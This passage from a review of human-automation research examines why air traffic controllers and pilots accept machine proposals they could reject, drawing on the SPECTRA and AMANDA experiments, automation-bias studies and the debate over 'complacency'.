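This argument comes from the theory, and the evidence from the six teams only partly supports it. They too had strong reasons to avoid negotiation, but they imposed their own views three times as often as they accepted the other's. The effort of negotiating explains why people stop discussing, but not whether they then impose their view or give way. That also depends on how much work each option involves, who has the authority to decide, and who will be blamed for a mistake. The SPECTRA experiments varied the authority to decide.

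### SPECTRA: who gives the machine its work?

SPECTRA was an experimental control position built around SAINTEX, an expert system originally designed for night traffic, when aircraft fly straight across a sector. SAINTEX could detect many conflicts but solve only the simplest, those between two aircraft in level flight. It turned one aircraft and later returned it to its route. According to Lemoine Pacaux, it also monitored the conflict in the meantime, so even this limited help could save a controller much attention.

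The group tested two versions of SPECTRA, each with two ways of dividing up the conflicts that SAINTEX could solve.

| Arrangement | Who gave a conflict to SAINTEX | Could the radar controller change this? |
|---|---|---|
| V1, explicit | The radar controller | Yes |
| V1, implicit | The computer, when it estimated that the controller had too much to do | No |
| V2, explicit | Either controller, but usually the planning controller | Yes |
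| V2, assisted explicit | The computer, unless the planning controller overruled it | No |

The first version involved only a radar controller. *Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) reports results for nine qualified controllers. Each handled 40 to 50 aircraft an hour, with about 20 conflicts, in traffic designed to overload them. They worked first without help, then in explicit mode and finally in implicit mode.

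Eight of the nine controllers rated their workload highest without help. Four had a lower workload in implicit mode and four in explicit mode. The researchers measured safety by dividing the number of near misses by the number of conflicts. On this measure the controllers did worst without help and seemed to do best in implicit mode. The more conflicts SAINTEX handled, the better the safety figure.

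Every controller met the three conditions in the same order, so practice could explain the results. It is a better explanation than chance, because if SAINTEX had made no difference, only about 4 per cent of such experiments would have at least eight of nine controllers agreeing on whether the unaided session was harder. The controllers were using unfamiliar screens and sending instructions by computer instead of by voice, and they had the most experience of this by the time they reached implicit mode. Each session used different traffic, so nobody could remember the conflicts, but the controllers could still improve with the equipment. Lemoine Pacaux acknowledges that the order did not remove this effect.

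She also describes six civil aviation engineers with little experience of real control who took part as trainees. The qualified controllers had far fewer unresolved conflicts in implicit mode, while the trainees did better in explicit mode. Each group preferred the mode in which it did worse. The trainees liked implicit mode because it spared them from allocating conflicts. The qualified controllers admitted that implicit mode was more effective but preferred explicit mode because they could take a conflict back from SAINTEX. This control was more important to them because they were legally responsible for any error.

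Lemoine and colleagues add that radar controllers disliked implicit mode because they could not change the allocation when SAINTEX's solution was not the best one. The controllers were sometimes left with a solution they considered inferior, but they had not accepted it, because they could not refuse it.

### When the planning controller holds the veto

The second version added the planning controller and a program called PLAF. PLAF displayed about thirty minutes of predicted traffic, with the expected conflicts and the periods when the radar controller would be overloaded. In the assisted explicit condition, PLAF selected the conflicts for SAINTEX to solve. The planning controller could overrule it and give a conflict to the radar controller, who had no control over the allocation.

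Three pairs of qualified controllers took part at the control centre for eastern France. This time the researchers varied the order of the conditions, so that each came first for one pair, second for another and last for the third. Each condition also appeared with each of the three traffic scenarios. The sample was very small, but practice no longer favoured one condition.

Lemoine Pacaux coded what the controllers said as they worked. With more assistance, they planned further ahead. The share of radar controllers' decisions made while monitoring a situation they already knew about rose from 19 per cent without help to 22 per cent in the explicit condition and 32 per cent in the assisted one. The two controllers also cooperated more easily. The share of their goal-related exchanges that made the other's task easier rose from 69 per cent without help to 83 and 85 per cent with it, and they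 spent less of their talk resolving clashes.

When radar controllers could allocate conflicts themselves, 45 per cent of their remarks about goals shared with SAINTEX treated the machine's work as help, which Lemoine Pacaux calls facilitation. In the assisted condition, where they had no say in the allocation, the share rose to 62 per cent, and they paid less attention to clashes between the machine's actions and their own. Among planning controllers, who in that condition had to approve or overrule PLAF's allocations, the share fell from 80 to 63 per cent and attention to clashes increased.

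The controllers who had to decide what SAINTEX would handle looked harder for problems. Hoc and Marie-Pierre Lemoine similarly concluded in their 1998 analysis of the experiment that the more responsible controllers felt for the allocation, the more they criticised the machine's work. Radar controllers who had no part in the decision felt less responsible for what the machine did with their traffic.

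This is evidence that one of the two partners supervised less. It does not show that anyone accepted a solution they knew was poor. A radar controller who looks less critically at SAINTEX's turns may accept a bad one without realising it is bad.

Even the evidence for reduced supervision is thin. A session produced about 600 coded items, of which 8 per cent concerned cooperation with the machine, and fewer than half of those concerned goals. The change from 45 to 62 per cent therefore probably rests on a few dozen remarks in each condition. It is also harder to interpret because an increase in facilitation can include some routine checking. Lemoine Pacaux coded a remark as facilitation when a controller checked the altitude to which SAINTEX had sent an aircraft, and she describes the attitude of the controller who did not allocate as "simple mutual control".

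For the two controllers together, attention to clashes with the machine hardly changed, at 17 per cent in the explicit condition and 15 per cent in the assisted one. The planning controllers seem to have taken over most of the critical attention that the radar controllers gave up. This may be a sensible division of labour, because the planning controller sees a conflict earlier and often has more time to judge it. But it is risky if the planning controller then turns to other traffic, because the radar controller, who will be handling the aircraft when they meet, has not been looking for problems.

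Radar controllers left about a third of the sector's traffic to SAINTEX, and said in their questionnaires that they kept verifying what it did. They compared this checking with their ordinary work, where they always check automatic systems such as the radar display. People may overestimate how much they check, but these answers do not suggest that the controllers had stopped supervising the machine.

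The questionnaires also come closer than the recordings to showing that controllers accepted solutions they knew were not the best. Controllers complained that SAINTEX's solutions made aircraft burn more fuel and take longer, but used them anyway. They said that handing over distant conflicts helped because it left the radar controller free to concentrate on the difficult ones. In traffic of about sixty aircraft an hour, that help can be worth a turn that wastes some fuel.

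Controllers also choose less efficient solutions when no machine is involved. Lemoine Pacaux notes that they sometimes constrain a pilot simply to avoid adding to their own workload and risking being overwhelmed. When a controller stops a climbing aircraft below the level of another, the climb is less efficient, but the two will stay apart even if something distracts the controller at the critical moment. Many of the SAINTEX turns that would look poor if judged only by fuel were probably acceptable by the controllers' own criteria, which include how much attention a solution will need.

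Hoc has written that experts sometimes adopt machine solutions they know are not optimal, and he treats this as a form of complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey use the word differently, to mean checking the machine too little. The SPECTRA recordings are relevant to checking, but the flight-planning experiments are better evidence for Hoc's claim. Pilots in those experiments who took the eastern route called it a very poor choice soon afterwards, although they may not have thought so when they chose it.

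### A two-aircraft answer to a three-aircraft problem

Controllers also had a practical reason to be wary of SAINTEX. It treated a conflict as involving only two aircraft, while a controller might include a third. The following example, with invented positions, shows how this can cause problems.

AFR124, BAW456 and BAW678 are all flying level at 35,000 feet, at 8 nautical miles a minute, in airspace where the required separation is 5 miles. AFR124 is flying north and BAW456 is flying east. Their tracks cross 42 miles ahead of AFR124 and 40 miles ahead of BAW456. If nobody acts, they will pass about 1.4 miles apart in just over five minutes. BAW678 is also flying north, 7 miles to the left of AFR124 and 2 miles behind it. On its present course it will stay more than 7 miles from both other aircraft, so a conflict check does not flag it.

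A program that considers only AFR124 and BAW456 can resolve their conflict by turning AFR124 ten degrees to the left, so that it passes behind BAW456 with about 6.5 miles between them at their closest. But the turn makes AFR124 converge with BAW678. Those two aircraft will lose separation, coming within 5 miles of each other, in less than two minutes, and will eventually pass about 1.4 miles apart. If nobody had done anything, the first loss of separation between any two aircraft would have been more than four and a half minutes away, so the proposed turn gives the controller less time to act.

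An equally simple solution is for the controller to turn BAW456 ten degrees to the left instead, so that it passes about 6.5 miles ahead of AFR124 and more than 12 miles from BAW678. A program that compares only two aircraft has no basis for ranking this solution higher, because both solutions need a ten-degree turn and leave the same distance between AFR124 and BAW456.

According to Lemoine Pacaux, SPECTRA guarded against such dangerous turns by not offering SAINTEX any conflict that interacted with another flight. But the computer still decided which aircraft belonged to the problem. A controller may include a third aircraft because it is about to climb, because its pilot is likely to ask for a new route, or because one instruction would deal with two problems. Debernard and colleagues identify this difference between the computer's and the controller's definitions of a conflict as a weakness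 of SAINTEX, because its fixed strategy could hamper controllers. Guiost, Debernard and colleagues report the same difficulty with the second version of SPECTRA in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace*.

Lemoine and colleagues report that planning controllers gave a conflict to SAINTEX if its solution avoided the conflict, did not create others, and came when the radar controller had too much to do. By this rule, they would have kept the conflict between AFR124 and BAW456, because the proposed turn would create another conflict. This is sound use of expertise, since they judged the proposal against traffic that the program left out. Controllers in later studies also refused proposals that were sound.

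The rule has a weakness in heavy traffic, when planning controllers most need to hand over conflicts but have the least time to check whether a turn creates another one. To check this, they have to project several tracks forward, much as if they were solving the problem themselves. SPECTRA only let planning controllers accept or reject SAINTEX's solution. Lemoine and colleagues report that the controllers also wanted to be able to change when SAINTEX would send an instruction, or the strategy it used.

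### AMANDA: the controller states the plan

The Valenciennes group responded with AMANDA, short for Automation and Man-machine Delegation of Action. In AMANDA, a controller chose the strategy and a program called STAR worked out the details. Controllers had mainly used negotiation to settle strategy, so the designers left people the part of the work they most needed to agree on.

The controllers and STAR shared a screen called the common workspace, a visible version of the common frame of reference. A controller began by grouping the aircraft that made up a problem into a "cluster", then added a directive, such as turning one aircraft behind another, without saying when or by how much. STAR generated possible trajectories that followed the directive and chose one by weighing the distance between the aircraft, the number of instructions, the number and size of the deviations, and the controllers'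 preferences. The result was an instruction with an angle and a time, such as a turn of 30 degrees to the left at 22:35. The radar controller could issue it or delegate it to STAR.

In the three-aircraft example, a controller who saw the whole problem would put AFR124, BAW456 and BAW678 into one cluster and enter a directive to turn BAW456 ahead of AFR124. A controller who had overlooked BAW678 might enter the two-aircraft solution, turning AFR124 behind BAW456. STAR would calculate the turn, detect that it led to a new conflict with BAW678, and add BAW678 to the cluster as a warning. The controller could then change the directive, add a geographical limit, or tell STAR to ignore BAW678 and handle it personally.

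This restores part of mutual control. The program checks the controller's strategy against traffic the controller may have missed, and the controller checks whether the program's trajectory carries out the strategy. Debernard and colleagues say the workspace lets controllers "negotiate" with STAR, but they put the word in quotation marks. A controller could change the constraints and get a new trajectory, but could not explain to STAR why the old one was bad.

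With AMANDA, a controller also has to define the problem and choose an approach before the computer can propose anything, whereas SAINTEX could show a solution before the controller had decided how to handle the conflict. Pilots using the on-request version of the flight-planning program similarly had to set their limits first. A controller who has already decided that BAW456 should go first can judge the proposed trajectory against that decision.

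Guiost and colleagues cite experiments by Mica Endsley and David Kaber that give some support to this division of work. In a complex task modelled on air traffic control, people did best when they produced the solutions and the machine carried them out. Performance was worse when people and the machine shared the decision than when either decided alone. AMANDA falls in between, since a person chooses the strategy but the computer produces the exact solution.

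### What happened when controllers used AMANDA

Six professional controllers, working in three pairs, tested AMANDA for two days each. Each pair worked under the same three conditions but in a different order, with twice the usual number of aircraft. In condition A, the pair had the shared workspace but not STAR. In condition B, the planning controller defined the clusters and chose the strategies, and the radar controller could accept, change or refuse STAR's trajectories. In condition C, the planning controller still defined the clusters, but the radar controller chose the strategies.

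Debernard and colleagues judged condition B the best. In B, the planning controller had more to do than in A, while the radar controller's total activity stayed about the same because STAR sent some of the instructions. In C, the radar controllers were busier than without STAR. The controllers rated their workload significantly higher in C than in A, and the other differences in rated workload were not significant. If the researchers compared each of the six controllers' ratings in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, all six must have rated C as harder than A, because the difference could not have been significant with even one exception.

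Controllers created a cluster for 93 per cent of conflicts. In conditions B and C, they added a directive or a timed instruction to 75 per cent of the clusters and delegated 63 per cent of those to STAR. But they let STAR finish in only 24 per cent of the delegated cases, or about one cluster in nine. Typically, STAR turned an aircraft, and the radar controller sent it back towards its route before STAR did. STAR waited for a separation of 12 nautical miles, twice the 6-mile standard in the experiment, and controllers thought it waited longer than necessary.

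In the Valenciennes experiments, controllers accepted STAR's first turn, noticed that the rest of the solution was too cautious, and replaced it. This is the best evidence from those experiments that controllers can delegate part of a solution and keep judging it. Debernard and colleagues take it as a sign that the controllers were monitoring the conflicts properly. Accepting only part of the solution also avoided the all-or-nothing choice that SAINTEX had given them, since a controller could take a sound turn without the long detour that came with it.

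The radar controllers delegated 56 per cent of solutions in condition C, where they had chosen the strategy themselves, and 41 per cent in condition B, where a colleague had chosen it. However, they more often delegated a solution completely in condition B. One explanation for the higher overall rate in condition C is that people more readily hand over a solution based on their own plan. If so, AMANDA could lead controllers to check a trajectory less carefully when it carries out their own idea. They may also have delegated more in condition C because they had more to do. With three pairs, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

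STAR did not improve fuel use. Condition A had the lowest consumption in 66 per cent of the comparisons, though only by 1 or 2 per cent, and Debernard and colleagues attribute this to STAR's 12-mile margin. Guiost and colleagues report that the conflict alert never sounded, even with doubled traffic. But they report this for the whole experiment, which included sessions without STAR, so the lack of alerts cannot be attributed to STAR.

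The evaluation also did not test whether AMANDA protects controllers against poor proposals. The researchers did not plant bad trajectories, the way Layton and colleagues had planted the eastern route, and they did not compare AMANDA directly with SAINTEX. The controllers corrected a fault that was easy to see, an aircraft staying off its route longer than necessary. A trajectory that was safe only if a third aircraft did not climb would have been a harder test.

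Stating a plan to STAR also takes work. The controllers found the interface awkward, and Debernard and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of steps needed to enter a directive. This work matters most in heavy traffic, when a controller may find it quicker to turn the aircraft than to enter a directive for STAR.

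## What it means to accept a proposal one knows is poor

Hoc wrote that experts sometimes adopt machine solutions they know are not optimal, but "know" can mean several things here. A controller may issue a proposed turn while thinking that it wastes fuel, and that may be a good decision. A pilot who has flown around storms for twenty years may accept a finished route without thinking about how storms move. That pilot needed a reminder. Another pilot may notice the fault in a route only when a researcher asks about it afterwards, and needed to look at the route again before accepting it.

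### Three senses of knowing

Suppose a computer proposes that a captain divert to a nearby airport where fog often forms at dawn, which is when she would arrive. Another airport, slightly farther away, has no such problem. In this invented example, she could accept the proposal in three ways:

- Knowing acceptance: she thinks the farther airport is better and goes to the nearer one anyway.
- Unapplied knowledge: she knows about the fog and would mention it if anyone asked, but it does not cross her mind while she looks at the proposal.
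- Late recognition: she sees the problem only after accepting, perhaps because the first officer asks about the weather.

Unapplied knowledge often leads to late recognition, but so can new information. If fog is rare at that airport and she hears about it by radio ten minutes later, she made no mistake, because she did not have that knowledge when she accepted.

To show that the captain knowingly accepted a poor proposal, a researcher needs evidence that she judged it poor no later than the moment she accepted it. A remark in a think-aloud recording would do, such as "I don't like this one, but I'll take it." A plan she wrote down before seeing the proposal is weaker evidence, because the proposal may have changed her mind, perhaps for a good reason. In the best design, the researcher would ask her for a plan before the proposal appears and then ask her to rate both options as she accepts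 one. None of the experiments with pilots and controllers described so far did this.

To show that a pilot or controller failed to apply what they knew, a researcher has to establish that they had the knowledge and that it played no part in their decision. A questionnaire or a briefing can establish that they had it. Showing that they did not use it is harder, but a log of the displays they opened helps if using the knowledge would have required a display they never opened.

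A debriefing is enough to show late recognition, but it cannot show when the opinion changed. Someone who calls a route poor afterwards may have thought so all along, or the researcher's question may have suggested the idea. In the flight-planning debriefings, knowing the outcome could not have influenced the pilots, because they never learned whether the storms merged. They changed their minds after a second look at the same weather.

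Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) draw a related distinction in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of following machine advice. In weak automation bias, people follow a machine's cue, or the absence of one, without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, they follow it even though they are aware of such evidence. Strong bias is close to knowing acceptance, but a pilot can be aware of evidence against a route and still judge it the best one available. Neither category fits a pilot who checks the radar display and sees the storms but does not draw on his own experience to consider that they may move.

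### A false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, which show flight information on electronic screens. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. As the pilots prepared, the researchers reminded them that five indicators besides the message on the crew-alerting display could show an engine fire. During the flight, that display reported an engine fire that did not exist.

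Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire after the trial, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They said it would be safer to leave the engine running unless there were further signs.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots in this study and a later one "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire and cited them to justify the shutdown, though none of those indicators had been present. Mosier and her co-workers call this phantom memory.

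This is good evidence that the pilots had knowledge they did not apply. The researchers had mentioned the other indicators before the flight, so the pilots had the relevant information when the message appeared. The questionnaire alone would leave some doubt, since a pilot might work out the correct rule only when he reads the question.

The phantom memories make it unlikely that the pilots knowingly accepted a poor proposal. A pilot who believes he saw other signs of fire also believes he followed his own rule. Mosier's explanation is that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see, which would mean the mistake happened in the cockpit. The pilots may instead have acted on the message alone and misremembered seeing the other signs when they later had to explain themselves. The two explanations call for different remedies, but in neither did the pilots deliberately disregard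 evidence that the engine was fine.

Phantom memory is also a problem for research that relies on debriefings. If pilots can remember nonexistent support for a decision, they can presumably also remember doubts they never had. A pilot's later statement that "I knew that route was bad" is therefore weak evidence that he knew it when he chose the route.

An engine-fire message is simpler than the machine proposals in the flight-planning experiments. It is a diagnosis that calls for an obvious action, and the pilots could check it against a few specific indicators. A proposed route is harder to check because its main weakness may not appear on any display. If experienced pilots skip an easy check that researchers have just described to them, they are unlikely to recall what they know about storm forecasts without a prompt.

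Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. A later analysis of the data found that pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Similarly, controllers looked harder for problems in SAINTEX's work when they were responsible for allocating it. But the researchers did not assign the pilots' sense of accountability, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

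### Knowing which display to believe

A laboratory experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka shows that a general warning can have little effect. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that 80 undergraduates steered a symbol on a screen with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that told them when something needed a response and what to do. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

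Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed alert six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one participant followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

Everyone who had the aid correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate. On average, they guessed that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. So overconfidence in the aid, at least as they expressed it in the questionnaire, does not explain what they did.

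Skitka distinguishes two explanations for such errors. People may not look for other information before acting, or they may notice it and discount it. They may also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Only someone who notices what the gauge shows and discounts it could be knowingly accepting a poor instruction, and then only if they had concluded that the aid was wrong on this occasion, not just that it is sometimes wrong.

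The table sorts the main studies by what the researchers recorded.

| Study | Evidence of what people knew | What it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Flight planning, Case 3 (Layton and colleagues) | No doubts about the forecast in the think-aloud recordings; four pilots called the route very poor at the debriefing | Unapplied knowledge, then late recognition |
| Flight planning, Case 1 (Layton and colleagues) | Pilots approved a route on a small-scale map; those who enlarged the map to draw their own began to doubt the forecast | Unapplied knowledge, with a reasonable proposal |
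| SPECTRA (Lemoine Pacaux) | Controllers complained in questionnaires that the solutions wasted fuel and time, but used them | Knowing acceptance of less efficient solutions |
| False engine fire (Mosier and colleagues) | Reminder beforehand; correct rule stated afterwards; phantom memories | Unapplied knowledge |
| Gauge monitoring (Skitka) | Participants recalled that the gauges were always right | Unapplied knowledge or discounting |

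The SPECTRA controllers are the only good candidates for knowing acceptance, and they mostly gave up some efficiency to save attention. None of these studies recorded an expert judging a proposal dangerous and accepting it anyway. A9 is not an example, because he had just rejected the western route and probably thought the eastern one was better. S6 also recognised his mistake late, but nobody had proposed a route to him.

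There is good evidence that experts accept machine proposals they have the knowledge to reject, but much less that they believe the proposals are poor when they accept them. When they do believe this, they may still be right to accept.

### When it makes sense to take the worse plan

Accepting a machine's proposal is sensible when the loss from using it instead of one's own best plan is smaller than the effort of making that plan, checking it, and defending it to everyone who has to agree. It is an error when the loss is larger. The loss and the effort have to be measured in the same unit, such as minutes of delay.

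Suppose a controller's computer proposes a turn that will delay an aircraft by 60 seconds. She suspects that a smaller turn would delay it by only 20, so G is 40 seconds. Working out and checking the smaller turn would take her half a minute, which would delay each of the three other flights waiting for her instructions by 30 seconds, so C is 90 seconds. Because C is larger than G, she should accept the proposed turn, even though she knows it is not the best one.

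In an invented case of the opposite kind, a captain has plenty of time when his computer proposes a route between two storms. He has sketched another route that stays well clear of both but takes four minutes longer. If asked, he would put the chance of the storms closing the gap, and forcing an hour's detour, at one in five. The proposal therefore carries an expected delay of 12 minutes but saves four, so G is 8 minutes. He needs two minutes to check his own route and agree it with the dispatcher and the controller. Even if every minute of that work delayed the flight by a minute, C would be only 2 minutes, so accepting the proposal is an error.

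The captain could still accept the proposal without seeing the error. If he reads the forecast as certain, the proposed route looks four minutes faster. Unlike someone who knowingly takes a worse plan to save effort, he does not realise that he is losing anything. Comparing the routes more carefully would help only if it led him to think about the forecast.

C also shrinks as the work proceeds. Once a pilot has drawn a better route, C includes only checking it and getting others to agree. A9 and several other pilots in Case 3 already had a western route on the screen when they took the eastern one. Saving effort is therefore a poor justification for their choice, though it could explain why they did not look for a third route.

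G is unknown before anyone looks for a better plan. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one proposal in ten is poor and that a poor one wastes 20 minutes. Accepting every proposal then wastes an average of 2 minutes per proposal, so a complete replanning that takes five minutes is not worth doing every time. But if a half-minute look at the storms' movement would catch three out of four poor proposals, it would save an average of a minute and a half. That is more than the average time spent on the look and on replanning in the few cases that need it. A sensible captain would then check the storms' movement, which is the program's known weak point, and accept the rest of the route without checking it.

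The comparison is easier in the engine-fire study. Looking at the other indicators would have taken seconds, so C was very small. The pilots said that shutting down an engine on the message alone was the less safe course, so they made an error by their own standards.

Anyone applying the test must decide whose burdens to count. If an airline makes captains write a report whenever they refuse a proposal, C rises for the captain, but the passengers gain nothing from the report. Accepting a slightly worse route may then be sensible for the captain but bad for the airline. There is also no agreed way to weigh turbulence, fuel and risk against one another, so the test can settle only cases where one side is clearly larger.

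### Satisfactory performance in a changing situation

The G and C test treats each decision separately, but a controller has to keep the whole sector under control. Hoc and Amalberti (2007), in *Cognitive Control Dynamics for Reaching a Satisficing Performance in Complex Dynamic Situations*, review research on work in which people only partly control events, such as flying aircraft or controlling traffic. They argue that people mainly try to preserve "situation mastery", which assures them of reaching a satisfactory result with acceptable effort and attention.

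In their account, people adjust how they think to keep control of the situation. They can reason explicitly or rely on routine, and they can work from their own expectations or react to outside events. They use several of these modes at once, and the balance shifts with the demands of the task and their own state. A controller who foresaw a conflict five minutes ago is working mainly from expectation. An unrequested machine proposal is an outside event, so it may draw the controller towards reacting, particularly when traffic is heavy.

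This means C includes more than the time spent improving a proposal. A controller who spends half a minute perfecting one turn may also lose track of the other aircraft. The same point explains why a proposal can be inefficient and still satisfactory, as many of SAINTEX's turns probably were.

On the eastern route in Case 3, by contrast, the pilot's control of the flight depended on two storms staying where the map showed them. A captain who took that route after planning where to turn back if the gap between the storms narrowed would still have had some mastery of the situation, while one who had not thought about the gap would have mistakenly felt in control.

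Hoc and Amalberti's view could be used to excuse accepting almost any proposal. If "satisfactory" means whatever the operator was willing to accept, no accepted proposal can be too poor. The standard has to be independent of the operator's decision, such as the required separation, the fuel reserve, or limits the operator stated before seeing the proposal.

### The dispute over "complacency"

Researchers disagree about complacency for much the same reason. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers must establish how often an ideal operator would have checked before they call an operator complacent. A missed fault alone doesn't prove complacency, because an operator watching several things will miss some faults even with the best possible schedule of checks.

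Suppose a warning appears on a gauge for 10 seconds, and an operator with other duties can check the gauge at most once every 20 seconds. An operator who checks every 20 seconds will miss half of the warnings, and one who checks every 40 seconds will miss three-quarters. Only the additional quarter is a sign of complacency. An investigator cannot tell from a single missed warning whether the operator was checking every 20 seconds or every 40.

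*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply this missing standard. It models the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight with one automated task, and assigns a penalty to departures from it. In the model, the best schedule did not depend on how reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constantly reliable automation had higher penalties than the others, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient with time, which does not fit the conclusion that they performed poorly because they were complacent.

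Skitka's experiment provides a more practical standard because half of the participants did the same tasks without the aid. This group missed an average of 0.18 of the six events that the aid did not flag, while the group with the aid missed 2.44. People could evidently watch the gauges better than the aided group did.

But the aided group responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100, compared with 84 for the unaided group. It made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The aid therefore helped on balance, at least if every event matters equally.

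This does not show that the aided group checked the right amount. They steered no better than the unaided group and reported as much effort, so checking less brought no measurable benefit elsewhere. They might have kept most of the 11 responses and avoided some of the 6 errors by glancing at the gauge before following an instruction.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency itself. They call it a folk model, an everyday idea that seems to explain behaviour but has not been broken down into things researchers can measure. They first object that it replaces one label with another. An investigator might say that a pilot shut down a healthy engine because he was complacent, then cite the fact that he shut it down without checking as evidence of his complacency.

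Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that such models cannot be falsified and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. If a pilot who seldom looks at a display is complacent, and one who looks often but misses a fault is also complacent, no observation could count against the explanation. Complacency refers to inadequate monitoring of gauges, so applying it to A9, who compared two routes in detail and weighed them badly, stretches the term and explains little. They want researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

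Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 to this paper and related criticism. They defended three other concepts that their critics had called folk models: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and support these measures with computational models. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, so a researcher need not infer low awareness from a mistake and then use that low awareness to explain the same mistake.

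The reply shows that a concept about the mind can be scientific, but not that complacency is a scientific concept. To show that, researchers would have to measure pilots' checking separately from the errors that complacency is supposed to explain. They could record how often pilots look at the fuel display in the hour before a fault, compare this with a standard set in advance, and predict who will miss the fault. An experiment could also contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that complacency depends on competing manual tasks, which makes their version more testable.

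Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism of the word "complacency" is strongest when someone applies it after an accident, with no record of what the operator checked and no standard to compare it with. The criticism is much weaker against an experiment with a control group and a count of missed events. Even there, "complacency" only describes how much people checked. Researchers still have to find out why they checked so little and whether they gained anything by it.

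The label also affects blame. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that weak automation bias resembles complacency and can plausibly be associated with negligence. That charge is fair against a pilot who had time to look at five fire indicators and did not, but it would be unfair to a controller who followed a wrong proposal during a half-minute when four other aircraft needed instructions, unless someone could show that a competent controller would have found time to check.

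## The conditions under which experts accept poor proposals

A controller with half a minute and four other aircraft to instruct has little chance to question a proposed turn. Besides time pressure, researchers have varied how much other work people have, how reliable the machine has been, when its proposal appears, and whether anyone will ask for reasons afterwards. Some of these conditions make it harder for operators to form their own plan. Others make a check seem pointless, or keep the operator from thinking of the question that would expose the fault. When forming a plan is harder, accepting more proposals may be the right response, so a higher acceptance rate does not always mean worse decisions.

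### Competing tasks

An operator who has to steer, talk on the radio and supervise a machine can look at only one thing at a time. Checking the machine is often the easiest job to put off, because the delay usually has no immediate consequence.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiments on how well people catch an automatic system's failures in 1993, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Their 40 participants were volunteers, not professional pilots, and used a simplified flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, 24 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. Those whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third of the faults it missed. In the second experiment,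 16 people only supervised the system, and they caught nearly all of the faults it missed.

This is strong evidence that competing tasks make people miss a machine's failures, but weaker evidence about proposals, because nobody in that experiment had to judge a solution. The pilots who took the eastern route in the flight-planning experiment had no other task at all. They had difficulty weighing two routes, and a lighter workload would not have helped.

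Cockpit computers also tend to add work when crews are busy. Olson, in *Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes "clumsy automation", which reduces workload at cruise, when it is already low, and increases it during departure and arrival, when crews have to enter new routes and altitudes. Under heavy workload, people may concentrate on a few prominent cues, such as a finished route on a map, and ignore the rest.

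Olson warns that too little work is also harmful, because bored pilots monitor poorly. He cites the Yerkes–Dodson law, under which performance is best at a moderate level of demand. The law comes from 1908 experiments on mice learning under electric shock, so an airline cannot use it to determine how much work its crews should have.

### A long record of correct advice

Each correct proposal gives the operator some reason to check the next one less. Checking less is sensible up to a point, but a good record proves less than it seems to. After 200 correct proposals in a row, an operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent. Even that holds only if the next case resembles the previous ones, and 200 good routes in settled weather are almost no evidence of how the program handles two storms that may merge.

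Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied the automatic system's reliability as well as the workload. In their first experiment, some participants used a system whose reliability stayed at either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent throughout, while others used one that switched between these levels every ten minutes. People with the changing system caught 82 per cent of the faults it missed, compared with 33 per cent for those with a constant system. Even the better constant system missed one fault in eight, so the result concerns consistent reliability more than perfect reliability. People apparently watch a system more closely when its performance keeps changing.

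Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots would choose more of their own routes and share decisions with controllers. When an aid for detecting conflicts worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

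In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey add that controllers who missed this conflict had looked at the radar display less, which helps explain the result. But missing the conflict was an omission error, and the experiment did not test whether controllers would approve a poor solution.

The closest evidence on wrong advice after a run of correct advice comes from a simulated process-control experiment by Wickens and colleagues. The aid's first wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with controllers, giving them sound turns for weeks and then one that sends one of two conflicting aircraft towards a third.

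### Interfaces that ask only for consent

Under management by consent, a machine cannot act until a person agrees, which appears to keep the pilot in charge. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well this works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control, such as a new altitude). Each descent contained a different problem that should have led the pilot to refuse the proposed action or intervene.

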